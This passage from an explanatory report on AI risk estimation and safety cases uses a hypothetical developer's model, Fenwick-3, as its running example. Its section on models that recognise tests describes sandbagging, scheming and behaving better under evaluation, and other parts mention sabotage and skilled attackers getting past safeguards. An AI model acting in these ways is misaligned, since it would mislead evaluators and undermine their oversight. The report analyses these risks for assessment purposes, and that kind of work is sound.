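However, a percentile does not reflect how large the values beyond it are. A model with a 4 per cent chance of adding $10 billion a year, and otherwise adding nothing, has a 95th percentile of zero and a mean of $400 million. Cautious figures also compound. If Fenwick multiplied the 95th percentiles of four independent and equally uncertain factors, the true value would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding the result. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining upper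 bounds in this way makes comparisons between options incoherent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious inputs can backfire in later calculations.

When a risk tolerance is stated as expected damage, the mean of the estimate is the most defensible figure to compare with it, perhaps with a separate limit on the 95th percentile. The regulator could then build caution into the published rule and ask developers for their honest estimates.

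### Six levels of analysis

All three rules reduce a range of opinion to one number. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguishes six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. Applied to Fenwick-3, they look like this:

| Level | What the analyst produces | Ransom demands with Fenwick-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evidence that a hazard exists | The model can find flaws in hospital software |
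| 1 | A worst case | Criminals shut down every hospital at once |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | $1.06 billion a year |
| 3 | A best estimate | $106 million a year |
| 4 | One risk curve | The chance that a year's damage exceeds each amount |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | A separate curve for each plausible set of assumptions |

Level 0 is enough if removing the hazard costs almost nothing. A worst-case estimate is useful if even the worst case would be tolerable, but somebody can nearly always imagine a worse one. The upper levels matter when either choice has serious downsides, as with a model that many customers want.

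A single risk curve mixes uncertainty due to luck with uncertainty about which assumptions are right. Luck would make some years worse than others even if everyone understood the risk perfectly. Suppose ten experts all think there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that Fenwick-3 adds more than $1 billion of damage. If instead one of them thought this would happen every year and the other nine thought it never would, the average would still be 1 in 10, so a single curve would look the same at $1 billion.

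A family of curves shows whether the experts agree or are split, and the regulator should treat the two cases differently. If they agree, a trial year with a few hundred users would teach the regulator little, because a year without an incident is likely anyway. If they are split, the trial could show who is right before the model reaches the public.

To produce such a family of curves, an analyst runs one simulation inside another. The outer simulation picks sets of assumptions, and the inner one simulates many years under each set, giving one curve per set. Murray and colleagues left this out of the first version of their method to keep it simple, but they list it as a possible extension.

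Some risk analysts doubt that even a family of curves is adequate. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probabilities can properly express our knowledge of rare catastrophes, and discuss alternatives such as intervals. An analyst might say only that the yearly chance of a disaster is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50. This avoids false precision, but if the limit is 1 in 1,000, the regulator still needs a rule about which end of the interval to compare with it.

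### Three ways the comparison can mislead

Even a good rule gives the wrong answer if the estimate is wrong. A missing scenario is the simplest cause. Murray and colleagues' networks give unlisted routes a probability of zero, and they acknowledge that AI could bring new kinds of attack, such as AI agents using self-spreading programs against driverless cars. Suppose Fenwick-3 opened one unlisted route that succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts. Together with the 3 per cent that Fenwick already counts, the chance of success would be:

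1 − 0.97 × 0.99 = 3.97%

Fenwick's central estimate of uplift would rise from $106 million to about $154 million, above the limit before anyone considered uncertainty at all.

Dependence between steps can cause a much larger error. Suppose Fenwick has two safeguards, an account check and a filter on requests, and each stops 99 attackers out of 100. If their failures are independent, 1 attacker in 10,000 gets past both. But suppose 1 attacker in 20 is an expert who beats each safeguard one time in five, while the rest never beat either. Each safeguard still fails against 1 attacker in 100, yet the chance of getting past both is:

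1/20 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/500

That is twenty times higher, even though neither safeguard was badly built or copied from the other. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. An analyst can allow for this by adding attacker skill to the network as a shared cause of both safeguards' failures. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such links.

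The third problem is heavy tails, in which a few extreme outcomes account for much of the average. In Fenwick's lognormal distribution, the top 5 per cent of outcomes average $2.3 billion and contribute about 40 per cent of the mean. If they averaged $6.4 billion instead, the mean would rise from $283 million to about $490 million, while the median and the 95th percentile stayed the same. Murray and colleagues use distributions with a fixed upper limit, which excludes impossible values but can also exclude losses far larger than any the experts had considered.

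Past records are a poor guide to heavy-tailed risks because they may not include the rare events that cause the largest losses. If a cyberattack as costly as the one on Change Healthcare has a 1 in 30 chance of happening each year, ten years of records have a 71 per cent chance of containing none.

The shape of the tail does not always matter. Even if nothing could exceed Fenwick's 95th percentile, its mean would be about $222 million, so Fenwick would fail on the mean regardless of the tail. A regulator can ask for this kind of check before spending months arguing about the tail.

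### What testing can rule out

Fenwick could try to replace some of the experts' guesses with tests. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials with no failures, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

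*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a certain complication cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 100. If Fenwick's testers try 30,000 times to get past its filter and never succeed, the filter could still fail once in every 10,000 attempts. At that rate, criminals who made a million attempts a year would succeed about 100 times, even if their attempts were no cleverer than the testers'.

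Observation alone is not a practical way to show that the risk of a rare catastrophe is below a threshold. Showing that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million years without an accident. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers flight software that must have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

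Butler and Finelli also considered finding and fixing faults until the failure rate was low enough. Using data from an earlier experiment, they estimated that one program would need 23 repairs. Finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain after long testing rarely cause failures.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about the future than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone who starts with no opinion about a program, 1,000 hours without a failure give only an even chance of another 1,000, and a 1 in 10 chance of another 9,000. They apply similar reasoning to development methods: if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By that formula, a developer with eight harmless releases has a 90 per cent chance that the ninth is harmless too.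 That figure may be optimistic, because it assumes the ninth model resembles the others.

AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers, because they can send a model millions of requests overnight. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, but point out that doubt then shifts to whether the test set-up and the method of marking answers can be trusted. If Fenwick used another AI model to mark the answers and it missed half of the harmful ones, the true bound would be 6/*n*. Sending more requests would not correct the bound, or reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

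Littlewood and Strigini argue that the limit of what engineers can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, so no fixed figure marks that limit. Where a requirement is out of reach, they suggest that society could openly accept a weaker one, at least at first, instead of overstating the evidence.

### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

Evidence about Fenwick-3 will keep arriving after the regulator has made its comparison. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed tracking how close AI is to a cyber risk threshold with Bayesian networks, the diagrams of linked probabilities that SaferAI uses in its risk models. They break a threshold into measurable variables, such as the volume of phishing messages and the quality of defences. The network's final node gives the probabilities that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, and these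 change whenever somebody enters new evidence.

One of their suggestions is to treat an expert's opinion as if it were a small set of data. Suppose an expert thinks 3 per cent of attacks with Fenwick-3 will succeed, and the modeller gives this the weight of 100 attacks. If 7 of the next 100 real attacks succeed, the updated estimate is:

(3 + 7) ÷ (100 + 100) = 5%

Fenwick's central estimate of uplift would then be about $204 million, so Fenwick would no longer pass even on the median. If the expert's opinion had been given the weight of 1,000 attacks, the estimate would have moved only to about 3.4 per cent. The regulator would need to agree the weight beforehand, because it determines how quickly bad news can affect a licence.

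An analyst can also run the network backwards, from an intolerable outcome to its likeliest causes, or vary one input at a time to see which matters most. That could help a regulator choose early warning levels. Jackson and colleagues say that Bayesian networks have an advantage over Monte Carlo simulation because simulation typically needs established historical data. But analysts can combine the two, as Murray and colleagues do when they run simulations through a network filled with experts' estimates.

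The proposal has not yet shown that such a network would give the right warnings. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network, given only earlier data, would have predicted known incidents, such as a 2025 spying campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. They also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats that their products address, and that somebody must keep revising the network's structure as well as its numbers. They accept that society has to decide what is intolerable. Society also has to set the decision rule, for example whether a 30 per cent probability of "intolerable" is too high.

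### Reactor estimates and the accident record

Nuclear power offers the longest test of estimates like these. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed and the NRC published in 1975, was the first full probabilistic analysis of nuclear power stations. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, with an upper bound of about once in 3,000 years.

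In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the study's methods but found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its risk estimate. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island.

Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have destroyed or badly damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core per 4,000. The actual rate is three to five times the study's central estimate, but within its upper bound.

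The comparison is weaker evidence against the study than it seems. At the study's central rate, three or more accidents would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The study also examined only two American plants, while Chernobyl had a Soviet design without a comparable containment building. But a count that included early prototypes, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, which partly melted in 1966, would give a higher rate. Even 20,000 reactor-years of operation are too few to settle whether the study's rate was wrong by a factor of three.

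The study was better at showing what could go wrong. Regulators had focused on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk. Both occurred at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening.

The study was weaker on dependence between failures. When analysts did not know how closely two failures were linked, they often took the geometric mean of the two extremes. For two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100, the extremes are 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent and 1 in 100 if they always happen together, so they would have used 1 in 1,000. The Lewis group criticised this method as arbitrary. In March 1975, while the study was still a draft, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables that served many safety systems.

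Later analysts reported uncertainty more fully. In 1990, the NRC published a study of five plants that gave an uncertainty range for each. The mean frequencies of core damage from internal faults ran from a few in a million per year to a few in ten thousand per year. An inspector can use such differences between plants even if every figure is somewhat wrong.

A regulator that relied on the 1975 study's median would have expected too few accidents, but the upper bound would have been about right. AI risk models have less evidence behind them than that study, which was based on failure records for pumps and valves and on designs that changed slowly.

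### Whether some probabilities are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of licensing, think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI, because these are not based on past cases or a tested theory. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that astronomers can use physics and data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one occurs, whereas forecasters of AI extinction have to rely on personal judgement.

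Those judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Individual researchers disagree even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 per cent and Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero.

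A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare risks ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing. One standard score also gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to err on the high side.

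Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues in a reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, that people who reject numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. Numbers also show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Meanwhile, Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera had published articles predicting that Russia would not invade.

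The Ukraine example is better evidence for forecasting wars, which have happened many times, than for forecasting extinction. Hickman's suggestion that observers track who is wrong about AI in the short run is more useful. According to the tournament's organisers, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts, although being wrong about the speed of progress does not prove someone wrong about extinction.

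A reader of the original essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to work if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a government needs a justification before it limits people's freedom, so those who want restrictions must defend their risk estimates. A licensing law instead puts the burden of justification on the developer, and much of the dispute is about which arrangement is fair.

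To make uncertain forecasts more useful, a contributor to Gary Marcus's newsletter advises first working out which probability would change a decision. If the limit for extinction risk were 1 in 100,000, it would not matter whether the true figure was 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent, because both are far above the limit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends conditional questions, since knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance does little to help an official judge whether a given action would change that chance. A licensing regulator needs to know how much more likely a disaster would be if Fenwick-3 went on sale, but the tournament did not ask about any single model.

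*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write the catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often they would happen. This could keep a scenario's vividness from inflating its estimated probability. But part of the paper's argument depends on underwriters making smaller errors about larger calamities, which is doubtful because the largest calamities have the fewest precedents.

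The case for using probabilities is stronger for ransomware attacks on hospitals than for an AI-assisted epidemic. Past attacks have left records, and a forecast of the next year's damage can be checked within a year. An estimate for an epidemic can be tested only in part, because no study can measure how many people would try to start one.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no current method can distinguish an extinction risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 100,000. But that does not help a developer that has to show its model's risk is below the limit. Without a credible estimate, comparing the risk with the limit cannot justify a licence, so the regulator has to rely on fixed requirements or refuse the licence.

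## Writing the safety case and using risk estimates as evidence

The mean of Fenwick's estimate for ransom demands is $283 million a year, nearly twice the limit. But the estimate assumes that criminals can use every part of Fenwick-3 freely, so Fenwick narrows its license application. Anyone may use the model through the website, but only approved accounts may use its hacking tools, and a filter blocks requests that look harmful. Fenwick now has to show in its safety case that these safeguards reduce the risk enough.

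### The order of work

Fenwick sets out its safety case in a widely used notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. It starts with the scope: which version of the model it will release, to whom, with which tools and for how long. The scope affects how much a developer must foresee. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that a developer has to look further ahead to justify publishing a model's weights than to justify selling access.

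The next step is to write the top claim. Goemans and colleagues worded theirs without a number (the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk) because they thought nobody could yet test a numerical limit reliably. Fenwick has to use the regulator's number, but it has some choice about how much to claim beyond that. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between the strength of a claim and confidence in it. A developer can more easily be confident that the chance of a given amount of damage is below some percentage than that its system poses no cyber risk at all.

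Fenwick then breaks the top claim down into claims specific enough to test. It can split a claim into parts, such as one for each type of attack, or replace a claim about real attacks with one about test results. Splitting depends on a further claim that the parts cover the whole, and replacing depends on a claim that the tests resemble real attacks. Authors can easily leave these further claims unstated, and if one is false, the case can fail even when every test result is correct.

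After Fenwick attaches evidence to the lowest claims, it searches for defeaters and then states how confident it is in the result. It will usually have to revisit earlier steps. For example, if a tester finds that approved users are sharing passwords, Fenwick may have to narrow the scope.

### Inability, safeguards and reliable behaviour

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four groups. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm. For much more powerful systems, a developer can also defer to the judgement of credible AI advisers. A developer can combine these arguments.

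The simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model is not capable of causing the harm. Buhl and colleagues used it in their 2024 sketch, and Goemans and colleagues developed it in detail for cyberattacks. Their template starts from combinations of attacker, method and target, such as a person without technical skills who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that its model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To test this claim, the developer first measures how real beginners and apprentices score on hacking exercises with only an internet search, then gives the model the same exercises. It must also try hard to improve the model's results by giving it tools, refining the prompts and training it on examples, until more effort brings little improvement.

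Under the template, developers should check at least the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumption may be wrong, because Murray and colleagues' cyber study found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. A model could therefore be useless to a beginner and still save an expert weeks of work.

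Developers cannot test for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a way to take the model offline quickly. They note two defeaters: the harm may happen faster than anyone can respond, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product that is earning money.

A similar gap appears in the argument that a model cannot scheme, or secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that this argument assumes a model needs stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause harm by scheming, but does not prove that every path to harm requires them. The paper's worked case deals with this by examining each path and adding controls.

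Fenwick cannot make an inability argument, because its own risk model shows that Fenwick-3 would help criminals. Other developers are also finding the argument harder to make. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements. A developer can cite a failed test as some evidence that a model lacks an ability, but not a test on which the model gets full marks.

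An argument about safeguards suits Fenwick better. In 2025, Clymer and five colleagues published an example of one, in which testers measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. The developer uses the result to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up. Fenwick can put that estimate into its risk model.

Arguments that a model behaves reliably are the least developed. Marie Buhl and three other researchers sketched such an argument in 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it. The company would train the agent through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The case depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debating, being good at debating means being mostly honest, the agent stays honest after release, and its work can tolerate some errors. It depends most on the second claim, which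 nobody has established.

### Part of Fenwick's safety case

Fenwick's top claim is that selling Fenwick-3 through its website for the next 12 months, with hacking tools limited to approved accounts, meets the regulator's acceptance criteria. These are some of the claims underneath it:

| Claim | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The five listed scenarios cover the serious cyber risks | The regulator's list and a search by outside testers | A kind of attack nobody has listed |
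| Without safeguards, ransom demands would add an expected $283 million a year | The risk model, with the experts' ranges | Rare attacks cost far more than the experts assumed |
| Testing showed the model's full hacking ability | Repeated tests with tools and extra training | The model recognised the tests |
| The safeguards prevent at least half of the added damage | Attempts to get past the filter and the account check | The most damaging groups get past most often |
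| Unapproved users cannot reach the tools if any one safeguard fails | Tests with each safeguard switched off in turn | Both safeguards rely on the same login system |
| Fenwick can cut off all access within an hour | Unannounced drills | Managers hesitate to shut down a profitable product |

If the safeguards prevent exactly half of the damage, the expected uplift from ransom demands is about $142 million a year, just under the $150 million limit. Fenwick's best estimate is that they prevent 70 per cent, which leaves $85 million. Fenwick claims only half so that the argument still holds if that estimate is moderately wrong. A complete case would need similar claims for the other four scenarios.

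The scenario list determines which claims the case needs. The risk estimate is evidence for one of them, but it is uncertain. Even if the safeguards prevent exactly 70 per cent of the damage, the experts' disagreement leaves about a 13 per cent chance that the true uplift exceeds $150 million. The claim can still meet a rule based on the mean, but Fenwick should state that 13 per cent chance beside it. Otherwise an official could easily read "within the limit" as "almost certainly within the limit".

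The estimate cannot support most of the other claims. A risk model counts the risk from unlisted attacks as zero, so a low total is no evidence that the list is complete. A low estimate also cannot show that Fenwick tested the AI model properly, because the test scores are inputs to the estimate. The two fixed requirements, on unapproved users and on cutting off access, apply whatever the estimate is.

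The claim about safeguards needs separate evidence, and testers need to find out which attackers get through as well as how many. Suppose a skilled tenth of criminal groups always get past the safeguards and the rest never do. If that tenth causes 60 per cent of the $283 million in added damage, the true figure with safeguards is $170 million, and Fenwick-3 is over the limit. Fenwick would report only $28 million if it simply multiplied $283 million by a tenth.

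Fenwick's arrangement is only one possibility. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that guidance on how to put the results of risk analysis into safety cases was still underdeveloped.

### Why the safety case cannot replace the risk model

Fenwick's safety case could look persuasive without describing how any attack unfolds. A safety case is organised by which statements support which others, while a risk model lists events in the order they happen. The success of an attack on a hospital may depend on whether the hospital keeps its backups offline, but Fenwick's table doesn't mention backups. Touzet and colleagues add that a case can rest on a formal proof or on compliance with a standard, neither of which is a step in an attack.

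Replacing a safety claim with one that is easier to test can widen the gap between the evidence and the original claim. Goemans and colleagues' template replaces the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk with the claim that it cannot raise a beginner to the level of an apprentice, and then with the claim that it scores below the apprentices' mark on a set of exercises. A model might fail those exercises because it had to work alone, yet still be a great help to a criminal who could correct its mistakes.

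Touzet and colleagues also cite Leveson's suggestion that people writing a safety case would get better results by trying to show that the system is unsafe, which would make the work more like building scenarios.

Their objections are strongest when a developer has no risk model or doesn't show it to reviewers. When the risk model is part of the evidence, reviewers can check it for anything the argument leaves out. The remaining danger is that the modellers know which answer would support the safety case. Fenwick can reduce it by having independent experts audit the risk model before anyone drafts the claims that depend on it.

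### Why confidence falls as claims multiply

Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, and its authors are 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent and all of them must be true, the authors' confidence in the conclusion is only about 60 per cent:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

Barrett and colleagues tried this calculation on a small part of the Goemans template, the claim that a developer can detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer has one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. Barrett and colleagues gave these steps illustrative confidence levels of 60, 90 and 80 per cent. Allowing for four side-claims brought the overall confidence to about 20 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven components. They doubt that anyone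 could be so sure of claims that depend on how people and organisations will behave, and a full safety case has many more components.

Multiplying the confidence in each claim assumes that the claims are independent. A more cautious method, the sum of doubts, adds up the doubt in every claim and subtracts the total from 100 per cent. Ten claims with 5 per cent doubt each then give a confidence of at least 50 per cent. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this method too, but the lower bound holds without it. If the ten claims were always true or false together, confidence would be 95 per cent. The same ten judgements can therefore support a confidence anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent, depending on how the claims are linked. Fenwick's risk estimate and its claim about full testing rely on the same test scores, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too.

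Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because an author who splits one vague claim into five precise ones usually gets a lower figure, even though the doubts already existed. One remedy is to support a claim in two different ways. If Fenwick is 80 per cent sure that an automatic switch would cut off access in time, and equally sure that its staff could do it by hand, it can be 96 per cent sure that at least one would work, as long as the same fault would not stop both.

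Barrett and colleagues recommend Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety case writers first check that the argument is logically sound, and only then attach probabilities. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in the argument. Until somebody resolves it or accepts it as a remaining doubt, that claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, even if confidence in the rest of the case is high.

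They suggest searching for defeaters in three rounds, first among the people who wrote the case, then with colleagues who did not work on it, and finally with outsiders. The writers and their challengers will both be biased, but in opposite directions, like the two sides in a trial. In one example they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that the system could launch by accident. Since a large case may have dozens of possible defeaters, they advise starting with those that are most likely to be true and quickest to check. Fenwick could find out in an afternoon whether its two safeguards share a login system, so it should do that before starting a month-long study.

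Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities through a Delphi study with language models in place of human experts. Other people can repeat such a study exactly, unlike one that uses a human panel. But the gap between human and simulated experts in the cyber study suggests that the estimates may still be wrong.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible figures for confidence are very hard to obtain, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case. The figures can also change a licensing decision. Suppose Fenwick is 90 per cent confident in its argument. If the argument is sound, the expected damage is $85 million a year, and if it is wrong, $1 billion. The overall expectation is then:

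0.9 × $85 million + 0.1 × $1,000 million = $176.5 million

A 10 per cent chance that the argument is wrong is enough to put Fenwick over the limit. The effect is greater for rarer disasters. If a developer argues that a yearly risk is 1 in 10 million, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 20,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

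### Models that recognise tests

Fenwick's claim about full testing assumes that the model performs as well as it can when tested. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform (sandbagging) or behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deceive testers in this way.

Developers now take the problem more seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company also told potential investors that models' awareness of monitoring makes their safety harder to assess.

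Suppose a model behaves well in all 30,000 tests it is given. If it recognised none of them as tests, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If it recognised 90 per cent of them, and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in ordinary use, only the other 3,000 count and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognised them all, the tests provide no evidence about ordinary use. Testers cannot tell which case applies just by reading the model's reasoning, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

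A safety measure can seem more effective than it is if models behave better when they recognise a test. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training models to reason about written safety rules cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The trained models also recognised tests more often, so part of the improvement may have come from models behaving better because they recognised they were being tested.

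Developers can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, for example by building them from records of real sessions. Goemans and colleagues also suggest training the model on successful examples of the task, because an ability would be difficult to hide through such training. This can fail if the examples are poor. Another warning sign is a test score far below what developers would expect from earlier models in the same family.

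The problem is harder to rule out by argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 dealt with test recognition under the claim that the model could not undermine its own assessment. It supported that claim partly by citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. But a developer learns how reliable a model is largely by watching it work, so a model that could hide its abilities might also appear unreliable.

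Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant when the only concern is misuse by people. It still matters for Fenwick, because a model could hide its hacking ability from testers and later use it for a paying customer, which would make the risk estimate too low. Sandbagging would not affect Fenwick's evidence about cutting off access, since a drill does not depend on the model's cooperation. This is a reason to rest as much of the case as possible on safeguards outside the model.

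### What safety engineers criticise

Feakins and colleagues want developers to start their safety cases earlier, and they also criticise how people construct the arguments. For example, the Goemans template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues' version partly fixes this by stating how quickly the developer must complete each step, which a reviewer can check.

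They also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that developers could turn arguments for safety into hard standards, because safety cases are supposed to adapt to each system. But a licensing regulator may want more uniformity, since officials cannot treat four companies alike if each defines "prevents half of the damage" differently.

Their point about organisations is more persuasive. They read a paper from the UK AI Security Institute as implying that evidence about a company's culture and training matters only for less capable systems, and argue that such evidence may matter more as systems become more capable. Fenwick's ability to cut off access, for example, depends on whether a manager will do it at three in the morning, which nobody can establish by testing the model.

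Feakins and colleagues wrote an example safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format used in the safety cases of three-quarters of British military aircraft in 2014. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events, one involving a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims and the other involving a model that can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards.

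The weapons example shows how earlier decisions become part of the safety case. A model learns about dangerous materials from its training data, which is too large for developers to remove all such information. They therefore train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this sometimes fails, they also train it to reason about safety rules. Someone at the company must then decide whether to accept the remaining risks. These include a new risk from training on human feedback, which can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

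Unlike a list of final test scores, this gives a reviewer a record of what the developer did and why. But the top goal, as worded, includes no likelihood or time period, so a regulator could not compare it with a tolerance threshold. The paper also suggests that the ALARP principle helps when a harm is so severe that its cost seems infinite. This seems doubtful, because the cost of a safety measure could never be grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm.

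Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects for a different reason. He thinks asking developers to argue for safety harms their reasoning, and wants them to publish reports on the risk instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod safety case shows that not all safety cases do this.

### What developers publish

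Anthropic publishes risk reports of roughly the kind Greenblatt recommends. When it released one in February 2026, it expected to publish a new report every three to six months, in addition to the system cards that accompany each new model. The August report is 186 pages long and covers three main threats: misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend), AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks are not among them, so Fenwick's regulator would not find the answer to its question in the report.

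The section on misalignment resembles a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims, several of which have subclaims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's checks on them. Several later claims depend on it, because Anthropic treats not having observed severe misbehaviour as evidence that there is little to observe. If the first claim were false, much of the rest would lose its support at once. Multiplying the claims' probabilities would be misleading because they are linked in this way.

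The conclusions are in words such as "somewhat likely" and "very unlikely". In its assessment of a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic deserves credit for raising the rating when it became less certain, but a regulator with a numerical threshold could not tell whether a "low" risk met it.

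In the 2025 update to its safety framework, Google DeepMind defined a safety case as an assessable argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The company requires one for models that reach its critical capability levels, and an internal governance body must review and approve the case before general release. The process resembles licensing, except that the company is both the applicant and the regulator.

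According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version adds a lower set of "tracked" capability levels, so that the company starts assessing some risks before a model reaches a critical level.

Google DeepMind also estimates harm, but for a more limited purpose than Fenwick's. It uses its estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to decide which scenarios deserve most attention. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, it calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data. Prioritizing scenarios is a sensible use of weak estimates, but it avoids the question of how much harm would be too much.

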